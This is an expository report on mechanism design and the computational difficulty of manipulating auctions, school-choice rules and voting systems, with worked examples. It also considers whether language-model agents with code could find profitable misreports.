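# Can language models manipulate mechanisms? Bounded rationality and the designer's threat model

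## Mechanisms, misreports and bounded agents

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to write rules for collective decisions when each participant knows something the designer does not. A mechanism is a set of rules that maps participants' reports to an outcome, sometimes with payments. The reports may be bids, rankings, votes or answers to questions, and the outcome may be a sale, an election result or a child's place at a school. In *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, Nisan describes the field as unusual within economics for its engineering outlook, because its practitioners design rules much as computer scientists design algorithms.

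Participants can game many mechanisms by reporting falsely. Designers have often tolerated this, reasoning that a profitable lie is hard to find for people with little time and only a rough idea of what others will do. Language models now bargain and fill in forms on people's behalf, and their limits differ from a person's. A rule that parents or voters rarely manage to exploit may or may not be much easier for a model to exploit.

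### Types, reports and honesty

A participant's type is its private information, such as the most a bidder would pay for a painting or a family's true ranking of the local schools. The mechanism uses only what the participant reports. A misreport is any report that differs from the type, whether or not it helps the participant, and a manipulation is a misreport that gives the participant a better outcome than the truth would have. The term does not imply wrongdoing; in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, Conitzer and Walsh use it technically and grant that strategic voting need not be manipulative in the everyday sense.

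Let f stand for the rule that turns reports into an outcome, and let u_i measure how good an outcome is for participant i, judged by i's true type. A mechanism is strategy-proof if

u_i(f(truth, others)) ≥ u_i(f(lie, others))

for every participant, every type, every possible lie and every combination of reports that the others might send. Where money changes hands, u_i is the value of the outcome to i minus what i pays. Honesty does not have to beat every lie, only never do worse. And because the inequality holds whatever the others report, a participant in a strategy-proof mechanism has no need to guess what they are up to.

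Incentive compatibility is a weaker requirement than strategy-proofness. A mechanism is incentive compatible if honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no one gains by misreporting if the others are honest. Suppose two inspectors visit the same kitchen and each earns a bonus if their reports agree. If one is honest, the other does best to be honest too, but if one describes a clean kitchen as filthy, the other does best to say the same. The scheme is therefore incentive compatible but not strategy-proof. (Nisan treats the two terms as synonyms.) Conitzer and Walsh explain that economists mostly use a version in which honesty only has to be best on average, given what a participant expects the others to report. A participant who learned the actual reports might still gain by lying.

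### Auctions, school places and votes

In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If three bidders value a painting at 10, 7 and 4 and all bid honestly, the first wins, pays 7 and comes out 3 ahead. Her bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays, so raising it to 20 changes nothing, and dropping it below 7 loses her a painting she could have bought at a profit. The second bidder can win only by bidding above 10, and would then pay 10 for something worth 7 to him. Under the more familiar rule where winners pay their own bids, an honest winner gains nothing. She would do better to bid just over 7, but she doesn't know that number. Even in the second-price auction, a bidder has to think through the cases to see that honesty is safe, whereas in an obviously strategy-proof mechanism the worst result of honesty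 is, at each decision, at least as good as the best result of deviating.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism (VCG) extends the second-price idea to decisions of almost any kind. Participants report a value v for each possible outcome, the mechanism selects the outcome *a* with the highest total value, and each participant pays the loss that its presence imposes on the others:

payment_i = max_b Σ_{j≠i} v_j(b) − Σ_{j≠i} v_j(a)

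The first sum is the most value the others could have had without i, and the second is the value they actually get. With two identical paintings and the same three bidders, the bidders at 10 and 7 win one each and both pay 4, which is the value the third bidder misses out on. i's own value minus the payment equals the total value of the chosen outcome to everyone, minus a term that i cannot influence. So i does best when that total is as large as possible. The mechanism already maximises it when i reports truthfully, so a lie cannot increase that total.

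School choice involves no payments. Each family ranks the schools, and each school has a fixed number of seats and a priority order over students. Students who have a sibling at the school or live nearby typically come first, and a lottery breaks ties. The Boston rule, which the city adopted in 1999, fills seats in rounds. In the first round, each school gives its seats, in priority order, to students who ranked it first, and those places are final. In the second round, each school offers any remaining seats to unplaced students who ranked it second, and so on down the lists.

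Deferred acceptance, which Gale and Shapley published in 1962, starts in the same way but keeps every placement provisional. A student rejected by one school applies to the next on her list. That school compares her with the students it is holding, keeps those with the highest priority and rejects the rest, who in turn apply to their next choices. The process ends when a step produces no rejections. In *School Choice*, Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez compare the two rules. Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for students, while under the Boston rule a student loses her priority at any school she does not rank first.

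The remaining three mechanisms are voting rules. Under plurality, the candidate with the most first-place votes wins. The Borda count gives candidates points for their position on each ballot, and the candidate with the most points wins. With four candidates, a first place earns 3 points, a second 2, a third 1 and a last none. Instant-runoff voting removes the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, transfers those votes to the next remaining candidate on each ballot, and repeats until one candidate remains.

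Voters can easily manipulate Borda by burying a rival. *Strategic Manipulation in Elections* (Procaccia, Singh and de Raaij, 2026) gives an example in which two voters rank the candidates b, a, c, d and a third ranks them a, b, c, d. Candidate b wins by 8 points to 7. If the third voter moves b from second place to last, b falls to 6 and a wins. One such voter does little harm to anybody else, but the harm can grow when many voters do the same. *AI's War on Manipulation* (Faliszewski and Procaccia, 2010) describes a hypothetical election with two popular candidates, backed by 104 and 98 voters, and an outsider with 7 supporters. If everyone votes honestly, one of the popular candidates wins by 307 points to 306. If both large camps bury each other's candidate, the outsider wins with 216 points, although 202 of the 209 voters like that candidate least.

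### Two general results

A better voting rule would not help much. Gibbard in 1973 and Satterthwaite in 1975 proved the field's central negative result, now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It covers any rule that accepts every possible ranking, picks a single winner without using chance, and lets each of three or more candidates win under some combination of votes. Such a rule is strategy-proof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one particular voter's favourite always wins.

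Every way around the theorem relaxes some part of that description. With two candidates, majority vote is strategy-proof. If the mechanism can use payments, VCG is strategy-proof. If the options lie along a line, like tax rates, and voters prefer the closer options on each side of their favourite, then choosing the median voter's favourite is strategy-proof. Deferred acceptance also relies on restricted preferences. A student cares only about her own seat, not how the rule distributes the others, so most of the preferences that the theorem allows for never arise.

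The revelation principle is a more hopeful result. If any mechanism, however roundabout, produces a good outcome when participants play their equilibrium strategies, then another mechanism can produce the same outcome by asking people for their types directly, while giving them no reason to lie. If the original strategies were best whatever anyone else did, the new mechanism is strategy-proof; if they were best only against each other, it is incentive compatible. Roger Myerson recalled in a laureate's lecture on the Nobel Prize (2018) website that several economists found the principle independently between 1977 and 1981. It is the standard justification for studying truthful mechanisms almost exclusively, since a designer appears to lose nothing by using only them.

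As Conitzer and Walsh point out, the argument depends on participants being able to work out their best strategies, however much calculation that takes. When they can't, the original mechanism and its truthful replacement may produce different outcomes, and a designer can no longer assume that participants will manipulate a mechanism just because it can be manipulated.

### Three students and three schools

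In a small example, schools A, B and C have one seat each. Students 1 and 2 both prefer A, then B, then C. Student 3 prefers B, then C, then A. School A's priority order is 1, 2, 3 and school B's is 2, 3, 1. School C's priority order doesn't matter, because no two students ever compete for its seat.

Under the Boston rule with honest rankings, students 1 and 2 both apply to A in the first round, and student 1 gets the seat because she has higher priority. Student 3 is the only applicant to B, so she gets that seat permanently. Student 2 has the highest priority at B, but the seat is already taken when she applies in the second round, and she ends up at C. If she had ranked B first, she would have gotten the seat instead of student 3.

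Deferred acceptance fixes this without requiring her to act strategically. School A holds student 1 and rejects student 2, who applies to B. School B is holding student 3 but prefers student 2, so it rejects student 3, who then applies to C.

| Rule | Student 2's report | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | honest (A, B, C) | A | C | B |
| Boston | false (B, A, C) | A | B | C |
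| Deferred acceptance | honest (A, B, C) | A | B | C |

The two routes to B give the same assignment. Deferred acceptance gives student 2 her seat without her having to work out how to get it. Under the Boston rule she has to work this out herself, and an equally placed student who fails to do so ends up worse off.

### Bounded agents and the barriers in their way

Bounded rationality is decision-making under limits of information, time and computing power, where people settle for a workable choice because the best one is out of reach. A bounded agent is a participant with these limits. Much practical design has rested on the informal assumption that manipulations exist but bounded agents will not find them or will not use them. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez give a version of this assumption in a footnote, saying that a mechanism can fail to be strategy-proof without being easy to manipulate.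 They say this of a matching rule for hospitals and new doctors, but not of the Boston mechanism. Under the matching rule, a doctor could in principle gain by lying, but is so unlikely to succeed that honesty remains the sensible policy.

A barrier is anything that stops a participant from carrying out a manipulation that exists, and student 2 faces several. One is that she has to work out which lie to tell. With three schools there are only six possible rankings, so she could test them all on paper. Boston's high-school applicants had 18 schools open to the whole city, which makes 4,896 different ordered lists of three, and the result of each depends on the lists of thousands of other students. The problem is harder still under some voting rules, where finding a manipulative vote is NP-hard, which roughly means that no known method is fast in every case.

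The calculation also requires the right inputs. If student 3 had ranked C first, B would still have been free in the second round, and student 2 would have got it with a truthful ranking. If student 1 had ranked B first, a truthful ranking would have got student 2 her favourite, A, and the false one would have lost it. So the same misreport can help her, make no difference or leave her worse off, depending on reports she does not see. Dowding and van Hees (2006), in *In Praise of Manipulation*, write that a successful manipulator must know her own preferences, everyone else's, and how the mechanism works. They think these conditions are demanding enough to make manipulation difficult in large populations.

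The agent must also be willing to misreport. When critics told the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda that voters could exploit the Borda count, he answered, "My scheme is only intended for honest men." How far scruples deter misreporting depends on how people see the act. Dowding and van Hees argue that a Ralph Nader supporter who voted for Al Gore in the 2000 US presidential election was sincere, because that voter backed the best candidate with a real chance. Boston's school department even told parents to "consider choosing less popular schools" for a better chance at their first choice, and families who follow official advice are unlikely to feel that they are cheating.

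Some attacks also need partners. Under either school rule, student 2 cannot get into A by changing her own ranking while student 1 applies there first; she would need student 1 to apply elsewhere. Strategy-proofness doesn't prevent such arrangements because it covers only one participant acting alone. In the earlier auction of a single painting, with bidders at 10, 7 and 4, the second bidder gains nothing by bidding zero on his own. If he agrees with the first bidder to do so, the price drops from 7 to 4 and the two can split the 3 saved.

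These barriers had mixed success against people. *The Boston Public School Match* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues) notes that several British regions used comparable priority rules to place medical graduates, and abandoned all of them after participants gamed them. In Boston, about 80 percent of the students who submitted rankings in the first registration period got their stated first choice, but families had reason to state a first choice that wasn't their true one. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) found that some parents used sophisticated strategies and others used poor ones. The barriers had stopped some families and not others, which is arguably worse than stopping none. The city's school committee voted in July 2005 to switch to deferred acceptance.

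Faliszewski and Procaccia warned in 2010 that software agents built to maximise their owners' gains have the patience and computing power to analyse an election thoroughly, and feel no moral obligation to vote honestly. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, point out that language models, by contrast, differ from both the calculating agents of the theory and the human subjects of past experiments, because they may follow formal instructions more consistently than people do, yet their choices can shift with the wording of a prompt.

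At this point, a designer needs to write down what computer security calls a threat model. Rescorla and Korver (2003), in *Security Considerations Guidelines*, define it as a description of the capabilities an attacker is assumed to have, in information, computing power and control of the system. The designer uses it to list the dangers to guard against and to openly rule others out of scope, since a determined enough attacker can break nearly anything. In their model for the internet, an attacker controls almost the whole communication channel but has not taken over the computers at either end.

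For a mechanism, the threat model is the designer's stated assumptions about what participants can know, compute and do, and what they want. What participants want matters more here than in network security, because the possible attackers are the people the mechanism is meant to serve, and most of them may not want to attack it. A school board that keeps the Boston rule because parents find it confusing already makes such assumptions, even if nobody has written them down. It assumes that parents have a brochure, some gossip about which schools are popular, and one evening to spend on the decision.

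## How hard it is to compute a profitable misreport

A voter who knows every other ballot can still fail to manipulate an election if working out the right lie takes too long. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees that profitable lies exist under any reasonable rule with three or more candidates, but not that anyone can find them. In *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) proposed that designers use this difficulty as protection, and looked for a rule under which the winner is easy to compute but a profitable lie is hard to find.

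The model assumes that the manipulator knows exactly how everyone else will vote but has limited time to compute. She only has to determine whether some ballot of her own would make a chosen candidate win. If that problem is hard with full information, it is at least as hard when she has to guess at the other ballots.

### What NP-complete means

Computer scientists judge a method by how its running time grows with the size of the problem, n. They call a method efficient if it takes polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. Exponential growth is much faster. When n is 100, n³ is a million steps, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

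A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a proof that one can check in polynomial time. The manipulator's question belongs to NP because the ballot itself is the proof, and anyone can add it to the others and count. Finding that ballot may be harder. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other NP problem can be efficiently translated into it, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would solve every NP problem quickly. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones.

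### A fast method for Borda and similar rules

Bartholdi and colleagues first showed that computational difficulty does not protect most familiar voting rules from manipulation. A manipulator can use a greedy algorithm, which fills in her ballot from the top and never revises a choice. She puts her chosen candidate first, then fills each later position with any remaining candidate who can take it without stopping the chosen candidate from winning. If she reaches a position that no remaining candidate can fill this way, no ballot will make her chosen candidate win.

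Procaccia (2021), in *Strategic Manipulation*, runs the algorithm on the small Borda election from the previous section. Two voters rank the candidates b, a, c, d, and the third wants candidate a to win. The first two ballots give b 6 points, a 4, c 2 and d none. When the third voter ranks candidate a first, its total rises to 7.

| Position to fill | Points it carries | Candidate tried | That candidate's total | Outcome |
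|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 2 | b | 8 | rejected, b would beat a |
| Second | 2 | c | 4 | placed |
| Third | 1 | b | 7 | rejected, b would tie with a |
| Third | 1 | d | 1 | placed |
| Last | 0 | b | 6 | placed |

The finished ballot is a, c, d, b, and a wins by 7 points to 6. The search took five checks. With ten candidates it would take at most 45, although there are 3,628,800 possible rankings. To get the best result she can, a voter can run the algorithm for her favourite, then her second choice, and so on.

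The algorithm's early choices never keep it from finding a winning ballot when one exists, provided that the rule gives each candidate a score, elects the highest scorer, and never lowers a candidate's score when a voter ranks that candidate above more rivals. To see why, suppose the algorithm gets stuck even though a winning ballot exists. Among the unplaced candidates, let u be the one that the winning ballot ranks highest, and put u in the next empty position. Only the other unplaced candidates are now below u, and the winning ballot also ranks them all below u, so u scores no more here than on the winning ballot. The chosen candidate is at the top, so it scores no less. Since the chosen candidate beats u on the winning ballot, it also beats u here. The algorithm could therefore have placed u, which contradicts the assumption that it was stuck.

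Plurality and Borda meet these conditions. So does Copeland's rule, which compares every pair of candidates by majority vote and scores each candidate by wins minus losses. Bartholdi and colleagues point out that the greedy algorithm would still work if a rule combined such scores, for example by adding 1/3 of one, 1/5 of another and 2/7 of a third.

### Two rules that defeat it

Second-order Copeland adds a tie-break to Copeland's rule. If several candidates share the top score, the one whose defeated opponents have the highest total score wins. Chess federations use a similar tie-break. It makes it hard for a manipulator to decide where to rank each candidate, because raising one candidate's score also raises the tie-break score of everyone who beat that candidate. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that manipulating this rule is NP-complete.

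Their proof encodes a logic puzzle as an election. The puzzle consists of statements that can each be true or false, and conditions such as "X is true, or Y is false, or Z is true". Deciding whether all the conditions can hold at once is NP-complete. In the election, each statement becomes a pair of candidates, "X" and "not X", who are tied with each other, so the manipulator's ballot decides which of them wins the contest. Each condition becomes a rival to her chosen candidate. The rival has beaten the three candidates named in its condition and catches up with the chosen candidate only if all three win their tied contests. The loser of each pair represents what is true, so a condition holds if at least one of its three candidates loses, which also keeps the rival behind. A ballot that elects the chosen candidate therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so any fast method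 for finding such a ballot could also be used to solve the puzzle quickly.

Bartholdi and Orlin proved a similar result in 1991 for a much more widely used rule, the single transferable vote (STV), which is the same as instant-runoff voting when there is only one seat to fill. *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (Walsh, 2010) lists the Irish presidency, the Australian House of Representatives and the Academy Awards among STV's uses. It also quotes Bartholdi and Orlin's view that STV was "apparently unique among voting schemes in actual use today" in being computationally resistant to manipulation.

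The greedy algorithm can fail under STV. Suppose a voter wants p to win, and the other ballots give p 5 first places, q 4 and r 4. If she ranks p first, q and r tie for last. Suppose the tie-break eliminates r, whose supporters all prefer q to p. Then q beats p by 8 votes to 6. If she ranks r first instead, q is eliminated, q's supporters all move to p, and p beats r by 9 votes to 5. The greedy algorithm cannot find this ballot because it starts by putting p first.

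### Few candidates and many copies

STV is computationally hard for a single voter to manipulate only if the number of candidates can grow without limit. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates*, observed that most real elections have few candidates and many voters. Fixing the number of candidates also fixes the number of possible ballots, which is six for three candidates, so a manipulator who knows the other votes can try every one.

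The same is true of a coalition if its members have equal votes. Ten voters can choose among six ballots in 60,466,176 ways, but who casts which ballot makes no difference, so there are only 3,003 combinations to count.

Manipulation can become hard again when votes carry different weights, as shareholders' votes do. Under Borda with three candidates, a coalition may have to put its favourite first and divide its second places almost evenly, by weight, between two strong rivals so that neither overtakes the favourite. This amounts to splitting a set of numbers into two halves with equal sums, which is the NP-complete partition problem. Conitzer, Lang and Sandholm's *How many candidates are needed to make elections hard to manipulate?* gives the number of candidates at which this hardness begins under different voting rules. For weighted coalitions, electing a chosen candidate becomes NP-complete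 at three candidates under Borda and STV, at four under Copeland, and at seven in a knockout cup with a random draw, but never under plurality. Under Borda and Copeland, a coalition that only wants to stop a particular candidate from winning has an easy task however many candidates there are.

Conitzer and Sandholm also warned early on that a software voter's strategy needs to be "designed only once (by an expert)", after which anyone can copy it to large numbers of agents, including those acting for people who know nothing about strategy. Conitzer and colleagues added that anonymous voters may have fewer scruples.

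Computational difficulty protects an election best when each voter has to overcome it separately. Even if the computation is hard, once one expert has solved it and shared the program, the next voter can find a profitable misreport with almost no effort. In Boston, some parents worked out good strategies and others did not. A shared program would close that gap by giving every parent a good strategy. A widely used language model could have the same effect even if nobody set out to distribute a strategy, because millions of people would be asking the same model for advice.

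### Worst cases and typical cases

NP-completeness describes the worst case. It implies that some elections are hard to manipulate (assuming no fast method for NP-complete problems exists), but it doesn't show how common those elections are. Faliszewski and Procaccia illustrate this with the partition problem, which computers solve quickly unless the numbers are very large. A hardness proof based on partition therefore gives a company little assurance that its shareholder votes are hard to manipulate when the holdings are of ordinary size.

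*Elections can be manipulated often* (Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan, 2008) considers a voter who misreports at random. Every voter's true ranking is drawn at random, and one voter then replaces her ballot with another random ranking. The paper proves that with three candidates, this change benefits her with non-negligible probability under any voting rule that treats the candidates alike and is not close to a dictatorship.

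The full version, Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, gives the bound. Let M_i be the probability that the random change succeeds for voter i. Let ε measure how far the rule is from being a dictatorship or a rule under which only two candidates can ever win, as the share of outcomes one would have to alter to turn it into one of these. Then, for some constant C,

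M_1 + M_2 + … + M_n ≥ C · ε⁶

If the rule also treats the candidates alike, the bound improves to C′ · ε², where C′ is another constant. Neither bound shrinks as the electorate grows, so at least one of the n voters must succeed with probability at least Cε⁶/n. This probability may be small, but it is "non-negligible" in the technical sense that it falls no faster than 1/n, rather than exponentially, so a program that keeps trying random ballots will not need exponentially many attempts.

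How much this says about computation is less clear. As Mossel and Rácz, in *Election Manipulation*, point out, the three-candidate theorem has no computational consequences, because a voter with six possible ballots can simply try them all. The version that matters came from Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel in *The Geometry of Manipulation* (2009), which covers four or more candidates. Their guaranteed success rate is

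ε² / (10⁹ · n⁴ · m³⁴)

where n is the number of voters and m the number of candidates. For ten voters and four candidates this comes to less than one in 10³³, which would be no practical help to anybody. The true rate may be far higher, since the formula is only a lower bound. What the theorem rules out is a rule under which successful random changes become exponentially rare. Mossel and Rácz later extended the result to rules that treat candidates differently, such as a search engine that bars some pages from first place in child-safe mode.

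All these theorems assume that every ranking is equally likely, and Friedgut and colleagues concede that real votes are far from uniform. They also note that the result would hold even if only a few voters could manipulate efficiently.

### Walsh's experiments

Walsh tested how hard it is to manipulate STV by writing a program to do it and timing the program. The program simulates the count round by round. In most rounds, one extra vote cannot change who is eliminated. When it can, the program explores both saving the candidate and letting that candidate be eliminated. The best earlier algorithm's worst-case running time grew as 1.62 to the power of the number of candidates, which is more than 10²⁶ for 128 candidates.

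The actual times were much shorter. With random votes, Walsh's program took an average of 0.09 seconds for 32 candidates and 32 voters, 3 seconds for 64 of each, and just under three minutes for 128 of each, on an ordinary desktop computer of the time. The earlier algorithm needed nearly two hours for the largest size. Walsh ran 1,000 elections at each setting, then repeated the tests with less artificial votes. Some came from a model in which voters tend to copy one another. Others were real votes, cast by ten teams of scientists ranking 32 trajectories for NASA's Mariner spacecraft and by a university hiring committee. In almost every election, the program quickly found a manipulation or proved that there was none.

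In many of these cases, the search proved that no successful manipulation existed. A single voter had a significant chance of getting a randomly chosen candidate elected only when there were few voters and few candidates. The searches took longest when there were many of both, but then the voter could hardly ever change the result. So in large elections, STV resists a single manipulator mostly because one vote rarely matters, and the difficulty of the calculation adds little protection.

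Coalitions have more power than single voters. A coalition about as large as the square root of the number of other voters, such as 100 members against 10,000 others, could elect a randomly chosen candidate about half the time. Larger coalitions also needed less computation. *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote* (Walsh 2009) had left open whether manipulation is computationally hard for coalitions in practice, and the 2010 experiments settle this only for coalitions whose members all cast the same ballot.

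The coalition's chances of success rose gradually with its size. In many NP-complete problems, the hardest cases cluster where the answer changes suddenly from almost always "no" to almost always "yes", while smooth transitions tend to occur in easy problems. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (2012) proves that the transition is smooth for a broad class of voting rules when votes are drawn independently from the same distribution, and suggests that coalitions may therefore not face a hard problem in practice. A gradual curve is at most weak evidence of this, but it is consistent with the timings.

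*Optimal Strategies in Ranked Choice Voting* (2024) applies an algorithm to polling for the 2024 US Republican primary and finds that several candidates would have done best by boosting somebody else. These are strategies for campaigns, not individual voters, but they come from real polling data rather than an invented election.

### Rules that stay harder

Defenders of the barrier can point to voting rules that are harder to manipulate. *Complexity of and Algorithms for the Manipulation of Borda, Nanson's and Baldwin's Voting Rules* (Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2014) compares Borda with two rules built from it. Each round, Baldwin's rule computes Borda scores and removes the candidate with the lowest, while Nanson's removes every candidate below the average. Computing a manipulation of either rule is NP-hard for a single manipulator, whereas for Borda it is NP-hard only once two manipulators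 have to coordinate their ballots.

Davies and colleagues then tried several quick approximate methods for finding the smallest coalition that could elect a given candidate. Under Borda, the best method found the true minimum in 98.7 percent of 32,502 elections with random votes, and in more than 99 percent when voters tended to agree. So Borda's computational hardness for coalitions is rarely an obstacle in practice. Under Baldwin's and Nanson's rules with five candidates, the same method found the minimum only about three quarters of the time.

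This is evidence that rules with several rounds of elimination are harder to exploit, but it is limited. When a method missed the minimum, it still found a manipulation, but used more voters than necessary. Davies and colleagues knew the minimum because they had computed it by brute force, and a manipulator could do the same with five candidates.

Walsh (2011), in *Is computational complexity a barrier to manipulation?*, also reports hard cases under the veto rule, where each voter names one candidate to oppose and the candidate with the fewest vetoes wins. Manipulation was hard to compute for a weighted coalition when the other votes were highly correlated and left the election finely balanced. Adding a single voter whose vote was uncorrelated with the rest made the problem easy again. Walsh also describes rules that designers have deliberately made harder to manipulate, for instance by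 adding a preliminary round that pairs off the candidates and drops the loser of each pair. The proofs that these rules are hard to manipulate are again about the worst case.

### Reasoning in text and running code

A language model that can only write text has to calculate much as a person does on scratch paper. It could follow the greedy algorithm through the small Borda election, which takes five checks. Trying every ballot is harder, because five candidates allow 120 rankings and the model would have to complete 120 counts without a mistake. Under STV, each count would also have its own eliminations and transfers.

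A model that can write and run code has to write the counting rule correctly only once. The program then loops over all the rankings, counts the election with each, and keeps the ballot with the best result. Such a program is an oracle in this report's sense and is short enough for current models to write routinely. The table assumes that the program can count a million elections a second.

| Candidates | Possible rankings | Time to try them all |
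|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | about a ten-thousandth of a second |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 4 seconds |
| 12 | 479,001,600 | 8 minutes |
| 15 | 1.3 trillion | 15 days |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 77,000 years |

Under any voting rule, a model can try every possible ballot instead of reasoning about the rule if there are no more than about a dozen candidates. Second-order Copeland is NP-complete to manipulate, but that makes no practical difference with ten candidates. With more than about a dozen, a model would need a more efficient method, such as the greedy algorithm for Borda or Walsh's program for STV, both of which are published.

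The same approach works outside voting. Boston's 4,896 possible lists of three schools were far too many for a parent to test by hand, but a program could quickly run the assignment once for each. It would need the other families' lists, or a good guess at them, as input. The model would also have to code the rules correctly. If it gets the tie-break wrong, the program will search every list and return a bad one with no sign of error. And the model will write the program only if it considers misreporting in the first place.

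Published tests mostly measure what models can work out in text. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which the model reads an election in plain language and answers with a ballot, while the evaluator's oracle does the enumerating. Hoshino and colleagues found that models misreport thoroughly under the Boston rule, and caution that the depth of a model's strategic reasoning can vary with the computation available to it. Direct tests of models that may write and run code against a mechanism are hard to find. Until such tests exist, a designer should not treat a poor score on a text-only test as a sign of safety, because a model with a code interpreter could write the same program that the evaluator uses to mark its answers.

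## Mechanisms that count on participants failing to manipulate

If participants often fail to find profitable lies, a designer might do better with a manipulable mechanism than with a truthful one. The revelation principle seems to rule this out, since it converts any manipulable mechanism into a truthful one with the same outcome. Parkes (2008), in *Computational Mechanism Design*, explains the conversion as a simulation. Each participant reports her type to the new mechanism, which computes how she would have played the old mechanism and plays that way for her. Applied to the Boston rule, it would take student 2's honest ranking of A, B, C and submit the profitable lie B, A, C for her, so she has no reason to lie herself.

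The equivalence does not hold for bounded agents. If student 2 would not have found the lie herself, the truthful version still gives her the outcome the lie would have produced, and anyone who benefited from her failure to find it is worse off.

Halpern and Pass (2014) reach a similar conclusion in *Algorithmic Rationality* by letting computation reduce players' payoffs. In their opening example, a player earns $2 for correctly saying whether a large number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and can take $1 for not answering. Under standard game theory, the player should work out the answer however long the number is, because computation doesn't affect payoffs. Most people faced with a long enough number would take the dollar. Once payoffs account for computation, the revelation principle no longer holds.

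### Choosing a team

In 2004, Conitzer and Sandholm used this gap to argue for a manipulable mechanism. *The Cost and Windfall of Manipulability*, by Othman and Sandholm, restates their example in simpler form. A company is putting together a team for a manager, who may want a team of strangers, want a team that includes friends, or have no preference. She gets a utility of 3 if the company grants her preference, and any manager gets a further 1 from a team of strangers. The human resources director, who reports nothing, gets 2 from a team with friends. The mechanism uses no payments or randomness. Each cell of the table shows the sum of the manager's and director's utilities.

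| Manager's type | Team of strangers | Team with friends |
|---|---|---|
| Wants strangers | 4 + 0 = 4 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Wants friends | 1 + 0 = 1 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| No team preference | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

A manager with no team preference is still slightly better off with strangers, so if any report leads to a team of strangers, she will make it. A truthful mechanism therefore has to give her strangers too, unless it gives every manager a team with friends. When the three types are equally likely, the best truthful mechanism gives strangers to the first and third types and friends to the second, for totals of 4, 5 and 1.

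The only change in the manipulable mechanism is that it gives a team with friends to a manager who reports no preference. The total is 2 if she reports honestly. If she pretends to want strangers, she gets them and the total is 1, the same as under the best truthful mechanism.

The lie is obvious when there are only three possible reports. In the full version, from Conitzer's *Computational Aspects of Preference Aggregation* (2006), a manager who wants a particular team has to name its members. A manager who really wants that team already knows whom to name, but one who is pretending must find, say, five workers of whom no two are friends. This is the independent set problem, which is NP-complete. The company would have to solve the same problem itself under the best truthful mechanism whenever a manager had no preference, whereas under the manipulable one it only has to find two friends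 and fill the remaining places with anybody. Conitzer argues for switching to the manipulable mechanism because "if agents do solve the NP-complete problem, nothing is lost", and if they don't, total welfare goes up.

That increase leaves the manager worse off. When she fails to find the lie, she gets 0 instead of 1, while the director gets 2 instead of 0. The increase may also be short-lived, since NP-completeness concerns large cases. With 30 workers and teams of five, there are 142,506 possible teams, and a program that checks a million a second would check them all in under a fifth of a second. A manager who had a language model write that program would find a team of strangers whenever one existed, and the company's total would fall back to 1.

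### Manipulation-optimal mechanisms

Othman and Sandholm asked how far the example generalises. They write the designer's objective as

M(o) = Σ_i γ_i · u_i(o) + m(o)

where o is the outcome, the weights γ_i are zero or more, and m(o) covers whatever the designer cares about besides the participants' utilities. In the team example, m is the director's utility. They call a mechanism manipulation-optimal if it meets two conditions:

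1. When every participant plays her best strategy, the outcome o is the one that an optimal truthful mechanism would produce. (A truthful mechanism is optimal if no other truthful mechanism does at least as well in every case and better in some.)
2. If any participant fails to play her best manipulation and a different outcome ô results, then M(ô) > M(o).

A designer with such a mechanism would not need to predict people's mistakes, because every mistake would help. Othman and Sandholm assume that participants whose best report is the truth will give it, since the designer can announce which types those are. Mistakes therefore come only from manipulable types, which do better by reporting another type.

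They then prove that no mechanism meets the second condition if any participant has more than one distinct manipulable type. Two manipulable types are distinct if, for some set of reports from the others, their best manipulations lead to different outcomes. Suppose a participant has two such types, a and b. Fix the others' reports so that her best manipulation leads to outcome A if she is type a and to outcome B if she is type b. Let γ be her weight in the objective, and let D(o) be the rest of the objective, which is the others' weighted utilities plus m(o).

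If she is type a but makes the report that would be best for type b, she gets B instead of A. The second condition requires this mistake to help the designer:

γ · u_a(B) + D(B) > γ · u_a(A) + D(A)

But A is the best she can get as type a, so u_a(A) ≥ u_a(B). The inequality can then hold only if D(B) > D(A). Now suppose she is type b and makes the report that would be best for type a. The same argument gives D(A) > D(B), which is a contradiction.

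A mistake never helps the participant who makes it, so the designer can benefit only if it improves the rest of the objective. When two types can gain by lying, the best report for one is a mistake for the other, so the rest of the objective would have to rank each of the two outcomes above the other, which is impossible. The team example avoids this contradiction because only the manager with no preference gains by lying.

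Most real mechanisms do not escape this problem. In a version of the Boston example with a fourth school, D, student 2 has top priority at B and C but not at A. Students 1, 3 and 4 rank A, B and C first, respectively, so if student 2's favourite is A and she reports honestly, she ends up at D. Her best lie is to rank her true second choice first, which displaces student 3 if that choice is B and student 4 if it is C. For every mistake of hers to help, displacing student 3 would have to be both better and worse for the rest of the objective than displacing student 4.

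The proof depends on the strict inequality in the second condition. If the condition required only that mistakes do no harm, the designer would have to be indifferent between the outcomes of the two manipulations. Othman and Sandholm reject this weaker version because it would give a mechanism that is merely unaffected by mistakes, and they wanted one that gains from them.

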